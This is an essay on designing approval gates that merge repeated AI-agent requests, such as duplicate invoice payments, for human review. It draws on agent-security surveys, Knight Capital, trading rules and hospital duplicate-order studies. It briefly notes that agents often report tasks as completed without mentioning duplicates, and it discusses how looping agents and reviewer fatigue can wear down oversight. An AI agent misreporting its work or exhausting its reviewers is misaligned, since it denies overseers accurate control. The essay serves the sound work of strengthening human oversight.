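If a reviewer has already refused the action, the gate can return the same refusal, as SoundGate does. Otherwise, an agent in a loop could keep asking until a tired or less informed reviewer agreed. But the reviewer needs a way to reopen the case, because the reason for a refusal may no longer apply. For example, a payment refused because the delivery hadn't arrived becomes correct once it arrives.

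### Why "always allow" does the opposite

Many approval systems already store earlier decisions, but they use them to allow repeated requests without asking again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026. It describes six ways to reduce the number of prompts, and the most common is an "always allow" option. Merging repeated requests isn't among the six, although some systems may do so without documenting it.

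"Always allow" and deduplication both compare a new request with earlier ones. When the request matches, a deduplicating gate holds the action, while "always allow" executes it, so an agent stuck in a loop can repeat the action without another check. The permission also tends to last. The survey found only two systems, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policy, that offer any way to narrow permissions later.

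Another method in the survey is to approve every action that stays inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the computer. According to Anthropic figures cited in the survey, this reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. It works well for editing files or running tests, but it doesn't help with payments and emails, which have to leave the sandbox to take effect.

### The steps of the gate

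A gate that handles pending, executed and refused requests could work like this:

```
when an agent requests an action:
    put names, amounts and dates into a standard form
    broad = hash(kind of action, target)
    exact = hash(broad, all other fields that matter)

    in one atomic operation:
        earlier = requests with the same broad fingerprint
                  that are pending or inside the time window,
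                  except those that definitely failed
        record the new request

    if there are no earlier requests:
        PASS the request to the ordinary approval rules
    else if a pending request has the same exact fingerprint:
        MERGE the new request into its card
    else if a reviewer refused the same exact fingerprint:
        RETURN the refusal
    else:
        HOLD the request and show the reviewer the earlier ones
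```

For the invoice, the broad fingerprint covers "pay, supplier 17, invoice 1042". The exact one adds the amount and the supplier's bank account but leaves out the reference line, which the model may reword. Here is what the gate does over one morning:

| Time | Event | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent requests $1,200 for invoice 1042 | Passes it to the ordinary rules, which create a card |
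| 09:01 | The agent requests it again with a new reference line | Merges it into the card, which now shows two requests |
| 09:10 | The reviewer approves | Sends one payment and gives both requests its result |
| 09:12 | The agent requests the payment again | Holds it and shows the payment from 09:10 |
| 09:15 | The reviewer refuses | Records the refusal |
| 09:16 | The agent requests the payment again | Returns the refusal without a new card |
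| 09:20 | The agent requests $1,200 for invoice 1043 | Passes it to the ordinary rules |

The gate uses two fingerprints because a wrong merge does more harm than a wrong hold. If the gate merges two separate payments, one never goes out, whereas holding a correct payment only means that somebody has to answer a question. The gate therefore requires a closer match to merge requests than to hold one. For example, if the company pays the invoice in two instalments of $600, the gate holds the second instalment and the reviewer releases it.

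Existing tools use both kinds of fingerprint. ai-tool-guard hashes the tool's name and all its arguments in a standard form, although its documentation describes the hash as a way to match approvals to requests and detect tampering. AGATE uses a broader key that groups file changes by the file's location and web requests by their address, so a repeat with different content still triggers a review. A gate for payments should include the kind of action in its key instead of the tool's name, or it will treat a bank transfer and a card payment for the same invoice as unrelated.

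The gate has to look up earlier requests and record the new one in a single operation, as with idempotency keys. It should also keep the request as the agent wrote it. In ai-tool-guard, the reviewer can change the arguments when approving. If the reviewer reduces a $1,200 payment to $1,100 and the gate saves only the edited version, the agent's next request for $1,200 won't be an exact match.

If the earlier attempt definitely failed, a new request doesn't count as a repeat, and the agent can try again. If the outcome is unknown, the gate should first check with the bank, or resend the original request with its original key if the bank accepts keys. It needs to hold the repeat only if neither method shows whether the earlier attempt went through.

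### Choosing the time window

The right window for catching duplicates depends on the action. An invoice number should never be reused for a new debt, so the gate can keep a record of a paid invoice for years. For a reminder that the agent sends every Monday, the window has to be shorter than a week, or the gate will hold correct reminders as duplicates.

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) uses a fixed window for a narrower purpose. The receiver hashes the sender's identity and the exact bytes of the request, and answers a repeat within the window with the response it recorded for the first request. The paper distinguishes a network that delivers a request twice from a user who wants the same action twice. Comparing bytes works well for network repeats, but it misses a retry that the model has reworded.

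A window can also be too short by accident. AGATE keeps roughly the last 128 keys in each session, so if an agent pays 200 suppliers and then starts again from the top of the list, the gate might no longer have the keys for the first payments. Khan's gate identifies an action by the run as well as the key, so if the harness restarts the job as a new run, the same payment counts as new. For invoices, the gate's record has to cover all runs and all agents.

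### Where to put the gate

The gate should control the tool that sends the payment, not just pause the agent's program. OpenAI similarly advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Five of the six frameworks Khan tested could pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the program. An action in a parallel branch went ahead while the reviewer was still deciding. With real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It happened every time a model planned the two steps in parallel, but models rarely did so in ordinary customer-service tasks. A duplicate action in a parallel branch could therefore run before the reviewer has finished reading the request.

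With SoundGate in front of the tools, none of the faults Khan had measured led to an unwanted action, and each write took about a millisecond longer. Khan built both the gate and the tests, and the result applies only to actions that pass through the gate.

### What the reviewer should see

An approval card for a repeated payment has to show more than the payment itself. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends including the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the execution history. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* advises developers to show all the arguments. Many products show much less. The survey found that ChatGPT's actions and the agent Manus by default ask for permission with hardly any context.

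For the invoice, a useful card might look like this:

| Item | Content of the card |
|---|---|
| New request | Pay supplier 17 $1,200 for invoice 1042 |
| Earlier payment | $1,200 by bank transfer at 09:10, confirmed by the bank |
| What differs | Company credit card instead of bank transfer, new reference line |
| Number of requests | 14 from one agent between 09:12 and 09:19 |
| The agent's reason | "The first payment timed out" |
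| If you approve | The supplier will have $2,400 for a $1,200 invoice |

The approval card should show the earlier payment and its outcome as recorded by the bank or in the action ledger, since agents often report a task as completed without mentioning a duplicate. If the outcome is unknown, the card should show that.

The list of differences between requests may matter most. A new invoice number suggests a separate debt, but if only the reference line has changed, the model probably reworded the same request. The number of requests also helps, because 14 in seven minutes looks more like a loop than a second bill.

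"Approve" and "reject" are poor labels for the buttons. A reviewer who clicks "approve" might mean either that the original payment was fine or that the supplier should get another $1,200. Clearer options would be "same payment, send nothing", "separate payment, send one more" and "stop the agent".

### A loop while the reviewer is away

Suppose a faulty program requests the $1,200 payment twice a second, and the reviewer answers after ten minutes. By then, the program has made

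2 × 60 × 10 = 1,200 requests.

Without a gate, the company could pay the supplier $1.44 million. The results with other systems depend on how they treat repeats:

| System | Cards after ten minutes | Payments if the reviewer approves every card |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 1,200 |
| A separate card for each request | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Deduplication with a fixed five-minute window | 2 | 2 |
| Deduplication for as long as a request is pending | 1 | 1 |

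With the last system, the reviewer gets one card showing 1,200 requests, and a click releases one payment. If the program is still running, its next request matches a payment already sent, so the gate adds it to the same case and holds it.

SafeAI's default five-minute window may be too short here. If the window is fixed and starts with the first request, the first repeat after it ends creates another card. If every repeat extends the window, there is only one card. SafeAI's documentation doesn't specify which method it uses. The safest rule is to create no second card while the first request is pending, regardless of the window.

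If Airlock batched requests every ten seconds, the reviewer would instead receive 60 messages with 20 codes each. Requests expire after five minutes by default, so about half would have expired by the time the reviewer answered. The other 600 or so could still go out if the reviewer approved them all.

The example depends on requests continuing to arrive during the review. An agent that waits for each answer would make only one request in those ten minutes. A loop this fast is more likely to come from a script, a large group of helper agents, or an agent that can keep working while an approval is pending.

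### How often would a hold be right?

A gate can catch every faulty repeat and still waste most of the reviewer's time. Suppose 1 in 500 payments is a faulty repeat, and 1 in 100 is a genuine payment that happens to match an earlier one, such as April's delivery at the same price as March's. If the gate holds all of them, the share of holds that are right is

faulty repeats / (faulty repeats + genuine matches).

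For 10,000 payments, the results are as follows. Including invoice numbers in the fingerprint is assumed to cut genuine matches to 1 in 2,000:

| Out of 10,000 payments | Without invoice numbers | With invoice numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty repeats held | 20 | 20 |
| Genuine payments held | 100 | 5 |
| Total holds | 120 | 25 |
| Share of holds that are right | 17% | 80% |

If a hold costs $10 in delay and reviewer time, holding repeated requests is worthwhile only if a duplicate costs more than $60 without invoice numbers, or more than $12.50 with them. Either design could be worthwhile for a $1,200 payment, but without invoice numbers, five out of six holds are false alarms, and reviewers may stop reading the approval cards.

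These rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments with ten timeouts, the expected number of duplicates was between 0.05 and about 5.6, depending on the type of fault. If the gate also held five legitimate payments that matched earlier ones, between 1% and 53% of holds would stop an actual duplicate. A company should measure its own rates before it decides how much to hold, for example by having the gate record matches for a month without stopping anything.

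The table also assumes that the gate never misses a faulty repeat because of a missing or wrong invoice number. If the agent leaves out or mistypes the number in 8 of the 20 faulty repeats, the gate holds only the other 12. The share of correct holds is still 71%, but eight duplicates go out. The gate can reduce this problem by taking the number from the accounts system instead of the model's request. If there is no number, it can compare the supplier and the amount.

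### Expired cards and absent reviewers

Reviewers aren't always available, so most gates set a time limit. SafeAI denies a request after an hour by default, and Airlock does so after five minutes. For payments, denial is the safer choice. OpenClaw's design notes describe a gap in its current approval system, where a fallback setting can let a command run even after the approval request times out. With such a setting, a duplicate goes ahead if nobody reviews it in time.

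The gate also has to decide how to treat the next copy of a request after its card expires. If it treats the copy as a new request, a loop can fill the queue overnight. With a one-hour limit and one card at a time, a loop that starts at 6 p.m. creates 14 cards by 8 a.m. With a fixed five-minute window, the loop creates 168.

If the gate treats expiry as a refusal instead, it may block correct payments. Khan tested this approach with a separate program that rejected any action still waiting after half a second. SoundGate then refused both a new attempt and a late approval of the old one. This prevents duplicates, but an invoice that nobody reviewed on Friday evening would remain blocked on Monday unless somebody gave the payment a new identifier.

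A better solution is to record "expired" separately from "refused". The gate sends nothing, adds further copies to the same case, and lets the reviewer decide on Monday. It should count the time limit from the first request. If every repeat restarted the clock, a loop could keep its request from ever expiring or reaching a second reviewer.

The company can also arrange for someone else to answer. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. AWS recommends a second reviewer or a safe default, and monitoring the number of waiting requests. That number becomes misleading once the gate merges repeats, because the loop with 1,200 requests adds only one card to the queue, so the gate should also raise an alarm when the count on a single card grows quickly.

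If the gate returns a general error, the model may try again or look for another tool. A message such as "This payment is waiting for review, and you don't need to request it again" is more helpful, but only the gate can guarantee that a repeat has no effect. Khan recommends that the harness refuse the action if the gate is down, rather than send it unchecked.

### How deduplication can fail

The gate can merge two different requests by mistake. Jiang and colleagues tested a rule that treated calls with the same content as the same call. In two of four repairs, a call received a result that belonged to a different part of the program. Adding the call's position in the program to the rule prevented this mistake, but the rule then treated a call as new if the model had moved it elsewhere in the code. They prove that no rule based only on a call's immediate context avoids both problems. An invoice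 number helps identify a request because it comes from outside the program.

The gate can also miss a repeat that the model has reworded. At the rates measured for CapLease, a gate would miss about three of 20 faulty repeats with general matching and usually none with rules written for each tool. Exact matching misses every repeat that contains a new timestamp or random number.

The most dangerous failure can occur after the gate correctly merges repeated requests into one card. Suppose 1,200 paused requests are waiting for a decision on that card. If approving it resumes all of them and each sends its payment, the supplier gets $1.44 million from a single approval. Without the merge, the reviewer might have become suspicious after the first few cards.

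Khan used random tests to find a smaller version of this fault in an early version of SoundGate. If an agent resubmitted a held action with the approval requirement switched off, the gate could release it while leaving the original card open. A reviewer who then approved the card would release the action a second time. Khan fixed this by making a repeated submission leave the existing hold unchanged.

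To prevent this, the merged card needs one single-use approval for the whole case rather than one for each request. The gate uses it to send one payment, then returns the bank's response to all 1,200 requests. If the reviewer decides the supplier should receive a second payment, the gate creates a new approval for that payment alone.

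## Does holding repeated actions for human review work?

Nobody seems to have published a trial of merging repeated approval requests from AI agents. In such a trial, researchers would mix known duplicates into ordinary requests. Some reviewers would see a separate card for each request, while others would see repeated requests merged into one card. The researchers would then count how many duplicates each group approved and how many intended repeats it blocked.

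The closest experiment is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent. The researchers divided them among four approval screens. One showed an ordinary prompt, and another added the action's arguments. The other two also showed the policy and the agent's earlier actions, one in order of time and the other with related actions linked to show their combined consequence. These two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of arrangement. A card that merges repeated payments also depends on arranging known facts well. But the study tested permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result rather than repeated actions, and 12 decisions are probably too few to tire anyone.

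Research on even ordinary permission prompts is new. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents as they work. Stock markets and hospitals have dealt with repeated orders for much longer.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading. Its order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Repeated orders were therefore normal, and the router needed a count of the shares already traded to stop at the right amount.

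In its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the share count to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting for switching on Power Peg. A technician didn't install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

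On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had traded. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, owed another $3.15 billion worth, and lost over $460 million.

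Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders had triggered these emails, but the same faulty installation caused the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. Knight then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

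The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss was roughly $10 million a minute. Nobody could have reviewed those orders one by one. A single approval request covering all of them would have helped only if the router had stopped sending orders while someone read it.

A program could also have caught the fault without human judgement, because the 212 customer orders specified how many shares to trade. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An equivalent check for the accounts agent would compare the payments sent with the invoices due.

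### What the trading rules require

The US market access rule, 15c3-5, has applied to brokers since July 2011. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to keep out erroneous orders, including any "that indicate duplicative orders". This wording leaves each broker to decide when two orders count as duplicates. The rule also requires limits on the broker's total financial exposure, regular reviews of the controls, and a yearly certification by the chief executive.

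Article 15 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm to count how many times a trading algorithm has applied its strategy. After a number that the firm sets in advance, the system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The chapter on resilient trading systems was last updated in October 2025, according to the UK regulator's online rulebook, FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

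Unlike a circuit breaker, the EU limit can stop a loop in which every order succeeds. Staff also make one decision about the whole system instead of thousands about single orders. At Knight's average rate, a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped the faulty server after about seven seconds. A busy router would need a higher limit on ordinary days, or a separate limit for each customer order. But an execution limit would not stop an agent from paying an invoice twice, because two payments are too few to reach it.

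Little is known about how well either rule works. Knight's failure happened more than a year after the US rule took effect, but Knight lacked the controls the rule requires, so the case isn't evidence that those controls fail. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's loss from the failure was almost forty times as large, so brokers already had a strong reason to prevent such faults. The rules and the settlement don't show how many duplicate orders the checks stop or how many genuine orders they block.

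### Duplicate orders in hospitals

Better data comes from hospitals, where the software doctors use to order drugs and tests can compare each new order with existing ones and warn the doctor about a repeat.

In *Duplicate Orders*, Magid, Forrer and Shaha (2012) counted duplicate drug orders at a New York orthopaedic hospital every Tuesday for 84 weeks. Of 316,160 active orders, 5,442 (about 1.7%) were duplicates. In 76% of these cases, two different people had entered the orders. Many duplicates came from preset lists of orders that overlapped or that somebody had entered twice. The researchers used the purpose of each order to tell duplicates from legitimate repeats, so they didn't count acetaminophen ordered once for pain and again for fever. An accounts department has the same problem when two deliveries have the same price.

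The hospital edited its preset lists, trained staff and switched on alerts for selected drugs. Duplicates fell from 5.0% of orders in the first week to 0.8% in the last. Each measure's contribution is unclear because the hospital introduced several and had no comparison group. Staff were also still getting used to the system, which had gone live seven weeks before the first count. The paper gives two totals for duplicates in the final five weeks, 211 and 159, but either would be a large drop from 780 in the first five.

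A hospital tried something similar to an approval gate by allowing pharmacists to remove duplicate orders for certain drugs, but this didn't significantly reduce duplicates. Magid and colleagues blame the pharmacists' tools, which were two electronic systems with separate alerts, plus paper.

Alerts don't always help either. After another US hospital introduced computerised ordering with duplicate alerts, duplicate drug-order errors in two of its intensive care units rose from 48 to 167 over similar periods. Many alerts were false alarms, and some real duplicates triggered no alert.

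### A warning or a stop?

The best comparison between a check that warns about a repeated action and one that blocks it comes from orders for medical laboratory tests. *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared two checks at the Cleveland Clinic. One was an alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The other blocked the order until the doctor phoned the laboratory and justified the repeat. The alert was effective in 42.6% of cases and the block in 92.3%.

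Results vary widely for alerts that doctors can bypass. In *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests*, doctors cancelled only 24% of the hepatitis B tests that an alert had marked as probably redundant. In a study by Bates and colleagues, covered in the review *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals*, doctors cancelled 69% of the marked tests. Procop told Physician's Weekly that doctors at his clinic rarely read the pop-ups and often just clicked to close them.

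The phone-call rule covered more than 1,200 tests that a committee had agreed nobody needs more than once a day. Limiting the rule to these tests probably kept false alarms low. In an earlier evaluation of the clinic's block on duplicates, Procop counted 11,790 blocked orders and $183,586 in savings over two years, according to an abstract reproduced by IVTeam. There were no reports of harm. The savings don't account for the doctors' time on the phone.

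The 92.3% figure is the share of orders stopped, not the share of decisions that were correct. In the earlier example where 80% of holds were right, the gate held 25 payments, of which five were genuine. If only 7.7% of held payments went out, as with the phone call, the supplier would receive about two of the 25, so at least three of the five genuine payments would stay blocked. A strict stop therefore suits repeats that are almost never wanted.

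Stopping an action can also cause harm by delaying it. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial from 2006 of an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. The alert greatly reduced how often the two were prescribed together, but four patients got their treatment late, and the review board ended the trial early.

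Horng and colleagues tested a gentler method in a Boston emergency department. If someone had already ordered a test during the visit, its checkbox appeared in red before the doctor selected it. After adjustment for workload and other factors, unintended duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans. The raw counts fell less, by 39% and 18%. Drug duplicates were rare and didn't change significantly. The study counted a repeat as unintended only if someone later cancelled one of the two orders, so it missed duplicates that nobody noticed.

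The red box works because doctors see it before they decide. An agent's harness could add a note about the earlier payment to the model's prompt before the model requests another. But Li's experiments show that a badly worded note can make a model more likely to resend.

### Why people override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Experts judged 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate, so an override is often the correct response to a bad alert.

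In two Saudi hospitals studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the decision support program produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians there overrode 95% of all alerts. These figures cover every type of drug alert, but in some earlier studies duplicates were the most common type.

One hospital proposal comes close to merging repeated requests into one case. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts*, which concerns opioid orders with overlapping purposes, suggests sending a pharmacist at most one alert per patient in 24 hours, however many duplicates doctors sign. The pharmacist would then review the patient's whole list. This is a suggestion for limiting fatigue, not a test result. The risk is that a new and more dangerous duplicate could appear an hour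 after the review and trigger no alert.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that. Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and two reviewers each reject 300 requests:

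| Out of 10,000 requests | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 300 | 41 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 0 | 259 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 259 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

If only ten requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Measuring care requires requests that are known to be harmful.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The table uses this rate for the careless reviewer. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

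Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that reviewers tire. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, who may have differed in more than session length. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

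Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When the agent asked about every action, participants approved 96 of the 238 prompts for actions beyond its task (40%) and stopped the other 60%. That analysis was exploratory, and the actions differed from Anthropic's, but the gap between 60% and 14% suggests that no single catch rate applies to human reviewers.

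In the same study, participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67% of such actions when the rules required their decision. Writing the rules didn't necessarily make these participants less careful, because the rules determined which actions they saw.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

Longer-term evidence comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code from human authors declined in the same projects.

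Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults will also approve more and comment less, even if they review just as thoroughly. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

Experienced users may also shift their attention from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. However, an interruption may come too late to stop a payment.

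Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do; for example, it asked permission to run a script without showing the script's contents. Because the sample includes only problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

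### Which features of a gate the evidence favours

The settings differ in how often an alert is right, how long people have to decide, and what happens if nobody does anything:

| Setting | How often the alert is right | Time to decide | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's emails | All 97 came from a real fault | Up to 90 minutes | Trading goes ahead |
| EU execution limit | Depends on the firm's limit | As long as staff need | Trading stays stopped |
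| Bypassable hospital alert | Often low | Usually seconds | One click lets the order through |
| Cleveland Clinic phone call | Probably high | The length of a call | The laboratory doesn't run the test |
| Claude Code prompt | Probably low | Usually seconds | The agent waits |
| Review of agents' code | Unclear | Usually hours | The code stays out |

Knight's emails were correct every time but had no effect, because trading continued whether or not anyone read them. A gate for payments should therefore hold a suspected duplicate until someone responds. But Claude Code's prompts also hold the action, and testers still approved most of the dangerous commands with a click. The Cleveland Clinic required a phone call, which took more effort and meant giving a reason, though the study can't separate the effects of these requirements from that of the stop itself.

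The phone call may work less well for agents. A doctor who has to justify a repeated test may decide it isn't worth the trouble, but an agent can keep asking with almost no effort. Releasing the second payment should therefore take some effort from the reviewer. The system could require the reviewer to enter the number of the separate invoice that the payment is for, which is easy only if that invoice exists.

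Fewer cards should also help. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Merging repeated requests would reduce both the number of cards and the repetition. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a system that refers hundreds of harmless actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time a harmful one arrives.

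Anthropic's figures suggest that if merging a loop's requests meant that a reviewer saw a dangerous one early instead of after 50 others, the chance of catching it might rise from 5% to 17%. The reviewer would still miss five out of six, so a shorter queue is not enough by itself. A duplicate payment ought to be easier to spot than a dangerous command if the card shows the earlier payment, but nobody has measured by how much.

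The gate also needs a single record of what all agents have requested and what has already happened. Knight's router and the New York pharmacists had the authority to stop a repeat but lacked the information they needed to do it. The router had no information that its orders were complete, and the pharmacists had to work from separate systems.

For fast loops, the program should stop and then request human review, as under the EU rule. Claude Code's automatic mode has a related limit and goes back to asking the user about each action after it has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. For a payment loop, pausing the agent would be safer, because individual prompts could give the reviewer a long queue of identical requests.

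The four delayed patients show that urgent actions need a quick way past the hold. When a customer is locked out of an account, for example, someone on duty should be able to answer within minutes.

A company could test its own reviewers by adapting Anthropic's method. Every few weeks, the gate would show a card for a payment the company had already made and record whether the reviewer released it. The test would also need to include genuine payments that look like repeats, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The gate would have to block the planted duplicates even if the reviewer released them.
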